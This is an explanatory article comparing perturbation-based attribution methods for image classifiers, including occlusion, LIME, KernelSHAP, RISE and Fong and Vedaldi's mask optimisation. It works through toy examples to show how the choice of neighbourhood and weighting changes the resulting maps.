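# Explaining Image Classifiers by Perturbation: Comparison with Other Post Hoc Methods and the Choice of Neighbourhood

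## What does an attribution map of an image classifier claim to show?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "wolf", "husky" and "soccer ball". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of internal numbers that a training procedure adjusts on labelled examples. Reading those numbers does not tell a person why the classifier labelled a particular photograph "wolf". A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that is made after training and leaves the model unchanged. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, contrast post hoc explanation with transparency, the property of models such as small decision trees whose steps a person can follow directly.

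The usual post hoc explanation for images is an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a number for its influence on one class score. Papers also call it a saliency map or heatmap, and software displays it as a colour overlay on the photograph. Perturbation methods compute the map by altering parts of the image and recording how the classifier's output changes.

### Logits and probabilities

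A classifier is a function f from pixels to class scores. At the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, a colour image holds 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier for ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in many experiments in this field, turns them into 1,000 scores. A map explains one score at a time, so the same photograph has one map for "husky" and another for "wolf".

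Two quantities go by the name of score. The last layer of the network outputs one unbounded number per class, the logit z_c. A function called softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

Logits and probabilities rank the classes in the same order, but their maps can differ. Suppose three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, hence probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and covering a patch of sky lowers all three logits by 1. The probabilities do not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A map of the first logit therefore gives the patch a large value, whereas a map of the first probability gives it zero. The probability can also barely change when a region affects only one logit, if the network is nearly certain. If one logit is 12 and the other two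 are 0, and covering a region lowers the 12 to 9, the probability falls from 0.99999 to 0.9998, a change too small to see on most colour scales.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the same effect holds for derivatives, since two networks can give identical probabilities for an image and nearby inputs while the derivatives of their logits differ widely. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a network with an added term that shifts all logits by the same amount. It uses Grad-CAM, a method that works from the network's internal activations, to locate a soccer ball. With the added term, the map computed from logits highlights the upper left of the image instead of the ball, while the map computed from probabilities does not change.

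Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, since the training loss depends on them, but they make an exception for methods like Grad-CAM, whose derivatives become small when the network is nearly certain. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explain probabilities in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the perturbation method LIME, while a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), defines the quantity to explain as the logit. The choice may matter less for classifiers with many classes, since *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the two kinds of map differ less as the number of classes grows.

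### Local and faithful

An attribution map of one photograph is a local explanation. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, define this as a rule that predicts the classifier's response to images near a given one. The map does not show how the classifier responds to other photographs. A region that matters in one picture of a husky may be irrelevant to how the classifier treats huskies in general. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point, and add that features that matter in general may not matter in a particular image.

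Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the classifier uses, as opposed to what a person finds plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg formalised the distinction in 2020, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) still treats it as foundational. If a photo shows a dog in the snow, a map that outlines the dog will satisfy most viewers, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on the snow. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tests in which some methods produced convincing maps even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

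Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts a classifier's responses. Under this definition, anyone can measure an explanation's faithfulness by feeding altered images to the classifier and calculating the rule's prediction error. The result depends on which altered images they choose.

### Families of methods

Perturbation methods alter the input and compute the map from the changes in output, and most of them need no access to the network's internals. Gradient methods compute the map from derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Path methods add up these derivatives along a series of images from a reference image, often plain black, to the input image. Activation-based methods combine the network's intermediate feature maps, usually from a late layer, into a coarse map and enlarge it to the size of the input image. Relevance propagation distributes the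 class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels.

The distinction between gradient and perturbation methods is not a firm one, since a derivative is itself the effect of an infinitesimally small perturbation, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing*. They also cover 26 methods that remove parts of the input, and describe each by three choices: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it explains (such as the prediction or the error), and how it condenses the results into one number per feature.

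### The parts of a neighbourhood

The neighbourhood is the probability distribution over altered images, including their weights, from which an explanation is computed. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) represent it by drawing a random change from a stated distribution and combining it with the original image. They prove that no explanation is best for every neighbourhood. Specifying a neighbourhood for a perturbation method requires four decisions.

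Someone has to choose the regions, which are the groups of pixels that change together. LIME uses superpixels, patches of similar colour whose outlines roughly follow the contents of the picture. Kang and colleagues study vision transformers, networks that cut the image into a grid of squares and process them as a sequence, so they use those 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide, as the regions.

A perturbation method also needs something to put in place of the region it removes. LIME paints the region grey. Fong and Vedaldi try an average colour, random noise and blur. Kang and colleagues leave the patch out entirely, which works because a transformer accepts a shorter sequence. Sarpong and Commey show how much this choice can affect the result, using a model that multiplies two features, f = x1 × x2, with both equal to 1. A path method that starts from the reference (0, 0) credits each feature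 with one half. If it starts from (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature. Both results are correct, because each explains the difference from its own starting point.

Which regions are removed together also matters. Kang and colleagues remove one square at a time, which takes 196 altered images. LIME removes random combinations of superpixels, because an image with 50 superpixels has 2^50 possible combinations (more than 10^15), too many to test.

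The last decision is how much weight to give each altered image. In LIME, the weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered image and the original and σ is the kernel width. An altered image at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. A larger σ gives heavily altered images more weight.

### What a map can reveal

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a flawed classifier. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and fitted a simple model to features from Inception, a convolutional network. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. They then showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier,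 and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue. After the students had seen LIME's explanations of the same images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

The study is small and had no comparison group that took a second look without the maps, so some of the change may come from thinking twice. The flaw was also very crude. The map shows which region mattered but not which property of it. The viewer has to infer that the cue was snow rather than brightness, and this classifier also responded to light backgrounds. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example that region maps cannot explain at all, in which a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Switching superpixels on and off cannot express that reason.

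Classifiers that nobody designed to fail also rely on an object's surroundings. Kang and colleagues compared three versions of one vision transformer, each trained differently. For each image, they divided the largest drop in confidence from removing a square outside the annotators' box around the object by the largest drop from removing one inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential square lies outside the box. Over 26,317 ImageNet photographs that all three versions classify correctly, the ratio averaged 0.64 for ordinary supervised training, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, the last two being schemes that first learn from unlabelled images. Three networks can therefore agree on the label and differ considerably in what they use, although the ratio varies widely from image to image. In some images with high ratios, the decisive squares covered a watermark, and in some sports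 scenes they covered a person instead of the ball.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the box only approximates "what ought to matter". "Ping-pong ball" has an average ratio above 3 in all three versions, but the ball may fill a single square, and some boxes miss part of the object. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) applies the same idea to 18 variants of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, masking groups of related patches to compare how much the variants rely on backgrounds and similar cues. The stakes are clearer in medicine, where Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues recount how maps showed that some COVID-19 detectors relied on the edges of the X-ray, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart rather than on the lungs.

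### Three questions

The statement "the classifier used the background" can mean that the score falls when the background is absent, that the score changes when the background's pixels change slightly, or that the background alone is enough for the prediction.

Fong and Vedaldi search for the smallest image region whose removal makes the classifier's score collapse, which they call a deletion game. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the search on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, picked out the spoon rather than the jar full of sauce. They checked this by hand and found that perturbing the spoon lowered the score more than perturbing the jar. They also inspected ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce and found more spoons than jars. The same kind of check can refute a map. Another method had highlighted the rear bumper of a truck, but when Fong and Vedaldi perturbed the bumper,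 the score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

The gradient describes how a classifier's score would react to small changes in the image, but Fong and Vedaldi object to reading it as a map of what matters in a picture. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the list of weights. That list is the same for every image, which means the map for a photograph of a wolf is identical to the map for a blank wall. This gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it carries no information about what a particular image contains.

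The reverse procedure, called the preservation game, tests sufficiency by finding the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. People easily infer sufficiency from the effect of removing a region. Fong and Vedaldi call the spoon "minimally sufficient", but their experiment shows only that the score falls without it. It doesn't establish whether the network would classify a spoon on its own as "chocolate sauce".

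Toy classifiers show the difference exactly. Let x1 and x2 be the visible fractions of two regions. In the original image, both fractions and the score equal 1. The table gives the results for region 1.

| Classifier | Fall in score if region 1 is absent | Slope of the score as region 1 fades slightly | Score with region 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 × x2 (both regions needed) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 − x1 × x2 (either region enough) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
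| the smaller of 1 and 3 × x1 (a third of region 1 enough) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No two columns agree. The middle row is the one that causes problems in practice. If a classifier recognises an animal by its eyes and one eye is enough, removing either eye alone does not change the output, so a map made by removing one region at a time leaves both blank. Kang and colleagues note that their single removals miss such interactions between squares. In the bottom row, the classifier depends entirely on region 1, but the region contains more evidence than the classifier needs, so fading it slightly does not change the output and the gradient is zero.

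Each question therefore implies a different neighbourhood. For absence, the altered images lack only a region or two of the photograph. For small changes, every pixel stays close to its original value. For sufficiency, the replacement covers almost the whole photograph. LIME draws the number of surviving superpixels at random, so its samples range from nearly complete pictures to nearly empty ones. The kernel width then determines how far its map reflects absence and how far it reflects sufficiency.

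## How do perturbation methods turn altered images into a map?

A perturbation method collects altered images and the classifier's score for each. It then combines those scores into one number per region, and different ways of combining the same scores can produce very different maps.

The differences are easy to calculate for an invented classifier. Suppose an image has four regions, A, B, C and D. A, B and C each show a dog, and D shows the wall behind them. The classifier's score for "dog" is 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Each region is either visible or removed, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible images. Fourteen of them score 0.9, and the other two, the empty image and the image with only the wall, score 0.1.

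### Removal, output and summary

Covert and colleagues describe a method by how it removes a feature, which output it explains and how it summarises the effects, and they define each of these three choices precisely.

A network needs a complete image, so it has no score for "A and B only". The removal rule supplies one by extending the classifier f to a function F(x_S), where S is the set of visible regions and x_S stands for their pixels. F must equal f when every region is visible, and it must not depend on the pixels of the removed regions. Filling the gaps with zeros meets both conditions. Blurring fails the second, because a large object such as a mountain survives the blur and can still affect the score. Image networks commonly subtract the average colour of the training images from their input, so zero usually stands for that average, a dull grey, rather than black.

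The output is usually the probability of one class, but it can also be the classifier's error or, for a program that writes captions, the probability of a particular word. Using logits instead of probabilities can give different maps. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) mapped both for a photograph of an elephant. The three classes that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scored highest were all kinds of elephant. Their logit maps looked similar, but their probability maps differed, and the ears stood out as the part that decided between the three kinds.

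Once the removal rule and the output are fixed, every set of visible regions has one number. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter account of the same framework, calls this assignment a set function. In the example, the set function is the list of 16 scores. The summary reduces that list to four numbers, one per region.

Any removal rule can be combined with any output and any summary, and Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Their framework is less explicit about the neighbourhood. It takes the features as given, so it doesn't cover how to divide the image into regions, and it treats the weights of the altered images as part of the summary. Sarpong and Commey instead list the distribution of altered images as a separate choice that affects LIME, occlusion and RISE.

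### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a network locates the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In such a map, low values mark the parts that matter. Subtracting them from the original score gives the usual attribution for a region R:

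a(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the top label for each position of the square, and it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face but not the ball beside it. A map of one class score would not show this change. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activity inside a network is therefore a poor guide to which parts of an image affect its output.

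Occlusion has no standard settings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a square that moves in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, and mentions a variant by Zhou and colleagues that covers the region with random pixel values instead of grey. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64 × 64 pixel square moved in steps of 8 pixels when they compared occlusion with their own method. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, this gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 altered images. A pixel near the centre lies under 64 of these squares, so the software has to combine their values, for instance by averaging. Kang and colleagues remove single squares from a vision transformer's input without replacing them, which is also a form of occlusion.

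In the four-region example, removing A leaves two dogs in view, so A's value is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. B, C and D also get 0. The map is blank, although the score depends on the dogs. A square large enough to cover all three dogs would lower the score by 0.8.

### Prediction Difference Analysis

Zintgraf and colleagues also remove one region at a time, but they fill the gap with plausible content. The regions are squares of 10 × 10 pixels at every possible position. For each square, their method looks at the surrounding patch of 14 × 14 pixels and draws ten fillings that fit it, using a multivariate normal distribution, a simple statistical model of how the colours of neighbouring pixels vary together. It then averages the class probability over the ten fillings. If p is the original probability and q is this average, the square's value is the "weight of evidence":

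WE = log2( p / (1 − p) ) − log2( q / (1 − q) )

Each pixel receives the average value of all the squares that contain it.

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of the class, so a weight of evidence of 1 means the region doubles the odds. This scale keeps differences visible when the network is nearly certain. If removing a region lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.99, the drop is less than 0.01, but the odds fall by a factor of about ten and the weight of evidence is 3.3. Negative values mark evidence against the class. On a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported the label, while parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the body was evidence for the network's second-ranked class, "white wolf".

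A region now gets a high value only if the classifier uses it and its content cannot be predicted from the surrounding pixels. For example, replacing a patch of plain sky with a filling that looks much like the original will barely change the score. Whether that is an advantage depends on what the user wants to know, and there is a separate literature on how to choose the replacement.

The method is slow. An image 224 pixels wide has 46,225 positions for the square, so ten fillings per position produce 462,250 altered images. In 2017, Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 minutes to make a single map for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, a deeper convolutional network, even with a graphics processor.

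Realistic fillings do not help in the four-region example. The dogs in B and C remain visible whatever the method paints into A, so the score stays at 0.9 and A's value is again 0.

### LIME

LIME removes several regions at once and fits a surrogate model, a simple linear formula, to the resulting scores. Its standard software differs from the original paper in several details. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's default behaviour.

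LIME first divides the image into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift, which groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. Garreau and Mardaoui used about 100 superpixels per image. LIME then generates altered images, 1,000 by default. In each one, every superpixel has an independent 50% chance of being kept, and those not kept are filled with their own average colour. A vector z records the result, with z_j = 1 if superpixel j is kept and z_j = 0 if it is filled.

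Each altered image gets a weight according to its distance from the original. The software measures this as the cosine distance between z and the vector (1, 1, …, 1) that stands for the complete photograph. For vectors of ones and zeros the distance has a simple form, where k is the number of superpixels kept and d is the total:

D = 1 − √(k/d)

weight = exp( −D² / (2ν²) ), with kernel width ν = 0.25

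An image that keeps half of its superpixels has a distance of 0.29 and a weight of 0.50. One that keeps a quarter has a distance of 0.50 and a weight of 0.14. The weight depends only on how many superpixels are removed, so hiding a large superpixel in the middle of the dog's face lowers it by the same amount as hiding a small one in the sky.

Finally, the software fits the surrogate model by weighted ridge regression. It looks for the intercept b_0 and the coefficients b_1, …, b_d that minimise

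Σ_i weight_i × (score_i − b_0 − b_1 z_i1 − … − b_d z_id)² + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

The penalty in the last term keeps the coefficients from growing too large. With the default λ = 1 and 1,000 altered images, Garreau and Mardaoui consider the penalty small enough to ignore in their analysis. The coefficient b_j is superpixel j's value on the map. Users usually see only the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

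Ribeiro and colleagues originally described a different procedure from the one the software uses. They painted removed superpixels grey, measured the distance between the images themselves, and selected ten superpixels before fitting the coefficients. They also chose at random how many superpixels to keep, which produces many nearly complete images. The software instead uses a coin toss to decide whether to keep each superpixel. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of the altered images keep between 40 and 60 of them, so the software almost never tests an image close to the photograph it is explaining.

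Other packages have different defaults. DIANNA's *lime_image*, which wraps the standard code, sets the kernel width to 25 and uses 5,000 altered images. Since the cosine distance cannot exceed 1 here, a width of 25 would give all the altered images practically the same weight. DEEL's *Lime* uses Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and only 150 altered images. The description "LIME with default settings" is therefore incomplete unless it names the software.

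The four-region example is easiest to solve with equal weights and no penalty. Because the coin tosses are independent, each coefficient is then the mean score with the region visible minus the mean score with it removed. All eight images that show A score 0.9. Of the eight that lack A, six still show a dog and score 0.9, and two score 0.1, so their mean is 0.7. The coefficient for A is therefore 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and those for B and C are the same. For D, both means are 0.8, so its coefficient is 0.

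The intercept is 0.5, so the surrogate predicts 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1 for the original image, which is above the true score of 0.9 and impossible for a probability. The linear formula adds something for every dog, whereas the classifier needs only one dog to give a high score. With LIME's default weights instead of equal ones, A's coefficient falls to about 0.05, because the nearly empty images that reveal its effect get little weight.

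### KernelSHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from three properties that they think an explanation should have. The values, plus a base value for the image with nothing visible, should add up to the score. A feature that is missing from the original input should get 0. If the classifier changes so that a region's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is visible, the region's value should not fall. They show that, for an additive explanation with a given removal rule, only the Shapley values have all three properties. Their proof does not determine which removal rule to use, so two replacement colours can produce different Shapley values for the same image.

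A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a region's average effect on the score over all orders in which the regions could be added to an empty image. As a formula, with M regions and S running over all sets that do not contain region j:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ F(S with j) − F(S) ]

In the example, A raises the score only if it appears before the other two dogs. That happens in a third of the 24 orders, so A's value is 0.8 / 3 = 0.267. The formula gives the same result. Adding A changes the score from 0.1 to 0.9 only when S is empty or contains D alone. These sets have weights 1/4 and 1/12, which sum to 1/3. The wall gets 0, and the values of the three dogs plus the base value of 0.1 add up to exactly 0.9.

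With 50 regions, nobody can run through all the orders. KernelSHAP obtains the same values from a regression like LIME's, with no penalty and a different weight for each altered image. For an image that shows s of the M regions, the weight is

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of M. The weight is infinite for the complete image and the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier on both. In the example, the weights are 1/4 for images with one region, 1/8 for those with two and 1/4 for those with three. A regression with these weights returns 0.267 for each dog and 0 for the wall.

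The weights are symmetric, so an image with one region left gets the same weight as an image with one region removed, whereas LIME always gives the fuller image more weight. The contrast between the extremes and the middle grows with the number of regions. At M = 50, all images that show exactly one region have a combined weight of 1, and all those that show exactly 25 have a combined weight of about 0.08, spread over more than 10^14 images.

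Lundberg and Lee define the effect of removing a region using the classifier's expected score given the regions still visible. This expectation is hard to calculate, so KernelSHAP treats the regions as independent, fills the missing region with values from other images, and averages the classifier's outputs. If the classifier is also roughly linear, one can fill the region with its average value instead. KernelSHAP does not specify how to divide an image into regions. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee used pixels as the regions and 50,000 altered images.

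Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation gives a much smaller default of 2M + 2^11 altered images, or 2,148 for 50 regions. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) bases one of its sampling schemes on KernelSHAP's default behaviour. The scheme starts with the complete and empty images, then uses those with one region removed or one left, then those with two removed or two left, and so on until it reaches the set number of images. With 50 regions, 2,148 images would include only some of those with two regions removed or left.

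Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in the way Shapley values do. They told 52 people about three men who together earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, since the first two men share the first four dollars equally and the last dollar belongs to the first man alone. The participants' answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to the results of the other methods tested. This supports the idea that Shapley values match people's sense of a fair share, but it doesn't show whether a fair share is the right description of an image classifier.

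### RISE

RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, gives each pixel the average score of the altered images in which that pixel is visible. It needs neither a surrogate model nor superpixels.

Petsiuk and colleagues mask patches of an image rather than independent pixels, because isolated changes to pixels can have erratic effects on a network and an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2^50,176 possible combinations of kept and removed pixels. They start from a grid of 7 × 7 cells and keep each cell with probability 1/2. They enlarge this grid to 256 × 256 pixels, with smooth transitions between the cells, and cut out a window of 224 × 224 pixels at a random position, so the cell borders vary in position from mask to mask. Multiplying the photograph by the mask turns some parts black, leaves others unchanged and dims the pixels in between. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a later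 and more accurate convolutional network.

If M_i(u) is the value of mask i at pixel u, and N is the number of masks, the pixel's value is

S(u) = [ 1 / (N × E[M]) ] × Σ_i f(x × M_i) × M_i(u)

where E[M] is the average mask value, here 1/2. On a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50 also reported a cow, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training images contained few black sheep.

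In the four-region example, A gets 0.9, since every image that shows A contains a dog. The irrelevant wall gets 0.8, because seven of the eight images that show it also contain a dog. This is the average score over all 16 images, and RISE assigns it to any region that makes no difference to the score, so only the excess over this average is informative. Software usually stretches the colours from the lowest to the highest value, which hides the problem in a single map but makes the raw values of two images hard to compare.

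The high background also affects the noise, because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that keep a pixel, not the actual number. Suppose 55 of 100 masks happen to keep D and 48 happen to keep A, while the average scores remain 0.8 and 0.9. D's value is then 55 × 0.8 / 50 = 0.88 and A's is 48 × 0.9 / 50 = 0.864, so the wall gets a higher value than a dog. Using thousands of masks makes this less likely, although Petsiuk and colleagues still show some maps with noisy backgrounds.

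RISE is more similar to LIME than their descriptions suggest. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, as LIME's kernel width grows very large, its coefficient for a region approaches twice the difference between the mean score with the region visible and the overall mean score. For region A, this limit is 2 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.2, the value found above. With the same regions, replacement and coin tosses, the two methods would therefore produce maps that look identical after rescaling. In practice, the maps differ mainly because LIME uses superpixels with hard edges and RISE uses shifted, blurred grid cells.

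### The same regions, different values

Some methods also measure how much a region raises the score when it is the only one visible. The score is 0.9 with only A visible and 0.1 for the empty image, a difference of 0.8. The table shows this result with the others and adds a second classifier, which gives 0.9 if all three dogs are visible and 0.1 otherwise.

| Method | Images that determine A's value | A, if one dog is enough | A, if all three are needed |
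|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | complete image and image without A | 0 | 0.8 |
| Prediction Difference Analysis | the same two, with realistic fillings | 0 | 6.3 (change in log2 odds) |
| LIME, default weights | all 16, with more weight on fuller images | about 0.05 | about 0.36 |
| LIME, equal weights | all 16 equally | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KernelSHAP | all 16, with Shapley weights | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| A alone | image with only A and empty image | 0.8 | 0 |
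| RISE | the eight that show A | 0.9 (D gets 0.8) | 0.3 (D gets 0.2) |

The classifier's 16 scores are the same for every entry in a column, except that Prediction Difference Analysis puts them on a log scale. The methods differ only in which combinations they sample, how much weight they give each one and how they combine the scores.

The two classifiers behave in opposite ways, but equal-weight LIME and KernelSHAP each give A the same value for both. Both methods treat full and empty images symmetrically, so a dog that matters only when the others are absent gets the same value as one that matters only when they are present. A user who sees three regions with a Shapley value of 0.267 cannot tell which case applies. The user can find out by combining occlusion with the single-region test, which together need only 102 images for 50 regions: the complete one, the empty one, 50 with one region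 removed and 50 with only one region kept.

Most rows of the table can also be produced by fitting a linear surrogate, with different choices of images and weights. If the surrogate is fitted only to the complete image and the four images with one region removed, its coefficients are the occlusion values. If it is fitted to the empty image and the four single regions, they are the values for regions alone. With Shapley weights, they are the Shapley values. Covert and colleagues conclude that LIME generalises several other attribution methods in this sense.

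Methods that summarise the scores of the same altered images differently often give the regions different values but rank them in the same order. Pihlgren and Främling extend Prediction Difference Analysis to images that lack several regions, so that a region's value is the original score minus the average score of the images without it. They point out that this gives the same ranking as RISE, which averages the scores of images where the region is visible, provided that the sample includes every combination of regions. This may partly explain why, in their comparison of complete pipelines, the attribution formula affected measured quality less than the way they divided the image into regions.

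## What changes when the mask is searched for instead of sampled?

LIME, RISE and occlusion all fix their altered images, or the rule for drawing them, before the classifier scores any images. Mask optimisation scores one altered image, uses the result to adjust the mask slightly, and repeats until the mask has a large effect on the score. The final mask is the attribution map. Fong and Vedaldi introduced the approach in 2017 as "meaningful perturbation", and most later versions modify their objective.

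### The objective

A mask m gives each position u a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the original pixels and 0 replaces them, by default with a heavily blurred version. For deletion, the search looks for the mask that minimises

λ1 × Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ2 × Σ_u |∇m(u)|³ + mean over τ of f_c(image shifted by τ, altered by m)

The last term contains the class score after deletion, which is a softmax probability here. Without the other two terms, the search could simply blur the whole photograph.

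The term with λ1 penalises deleted area. Fong and Vedaldi use a mask of 28 × 28 cells, enlarged eightfold to the size of the image, and set λ1 to 0.0001. Ignoring smoothness, deleting one more cell is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.0001.

The λ2 term penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring cells. Because it cubes the differences, a jump from 0 to 1 in one step adds 1 to the penalty, whereas four steps of 0.25 add only 4 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.06. The mask therefore tends to have soft edges.

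The shift τ is the jitter. At each step, the software moves the image by up to three pixels relative to the mask, so a mask that works only when it lines up exactly with certain pixels scores badly on average.

Gradient descent minimises the total in 300 steps. Each step computes how the total would change with each of the 784 mask values, then adjusts them all slightly to lower it. Fong and Vedaldi contrast these 300 steps with the 5,000 altered images they cite for LIME, though each step also needs a backward pass through the network. The resulting maps are fine enough to compare parts of an animal. Across 3,558 photographs from 76 animal classes, the eyes mattered more on average than the feet in every class.

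### Deletion and preservation

The deletion game, which removes as little as possible, and the preservation game, which keeps as little as possible, can give opposite answers. In the four-region example, the smallest successful deletion is A, B and C together, because one remaining dog keeps the score at 0.9, while the smallest successful preservation is any one of the three. The table also includes the classifier that needs all three dogs and a search that combines both games.

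| Search | If one dog is enough | If all three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest deletion | A, B and C together | any one of A, B and C |
| Smallest preservation | any one of A, B and C | A, B and C together |
| Both at once | A, B and C together | A, B and C together |

When several masks are equally good, the search returns only one of them. A preservation map that shows only A does not show that B or C would have worked equally well.

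Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) found in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that, when individual pixels of photographs are masked, deletion usually marks fewer pixels than preservation, as in the right-hand column. This would make sense if the networks need many pixels together to recognise an object, so that damaging a few is enough to stop them recognising it.

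*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) combines the games in one objective, which rewards a high score for the kept part of the image and a low score for the rest. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Brinner and Zarrieß showed the network only the top-ranked 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of each image and averaged the loss of probability. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the loss was 0.139 with their masks and 0.174 with Fong and Vedaldi's. For the convolutional network ResNet-101, it was 0.196 and 0.260. When the top-ranked pixels were removed instead, the two methods gave nearly equal results on ResNet-101 (0.612 and 0.605). The combined search outlines objects more completely, but as the bottom row of the table shows, it no longer distinguishes a classifier that needs all the evidence from one for which any part of it is enough.

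The mask also depends on which score is optimised. When Brinner and Zarrieß optimised the softmax probability on the transformer, the mask for one animal covered only its head and tail, the parts that set it apart from other classes. When they used an objective based mostly on the class's own logit, the mask covered all the parts that indicated the class.

### Artefacts

A search that can set every pixel of the mask often lowers the score without removing the object. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that added sharp-edged shapes to the sky but left the pole it should have removed. GoogLeNet no longer recognised either picture. These masks resemble adversarial examples, which are images with slight alterations calculated to make a classifier give the wrong label, and are computed in much the same way.

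*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) discusses two reasons why such alterations exist. One is the number of pixels, which matters even for a linear classifier. Suppose a logit is the weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the logit reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, although no pixel has visibly changed. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move the logit by only 0.04. Artefacts therefore affect searched masks far more than sampled ones, because gradient descent moves directly towards the harmful combination of changes, which random sampling almost never finds.

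The other reason is that each layer of a network can amplify a change from the layer before, so a small change to the input in the right direction can grow exponentially with depth.

A mask has less freedom than an adversarial attack, because it can only blend each pixel with its replacement. Fong and Vedaldi found that blur is less prone to artefacts than a constant colour or noise, both of which can create sharp contrasts. Their coarse mask, smoothness penalty and jitter restrict the search further. These restrictions reduce the map's resolution, and they report that their method failed to produce useful maps for very small objects.

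### Fixed-area masks

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to the weights in the original objective. Score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so different values of λ1 and λ2 give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. The mask can change abruptly, as in the four-region example. If the penalty per deleted region is below 0.267, the best mask deletes all three dogs, because the total penalty is less than the 0.8 drop in score. Above 0.267, the best mask deletes nothing and the map is blank.

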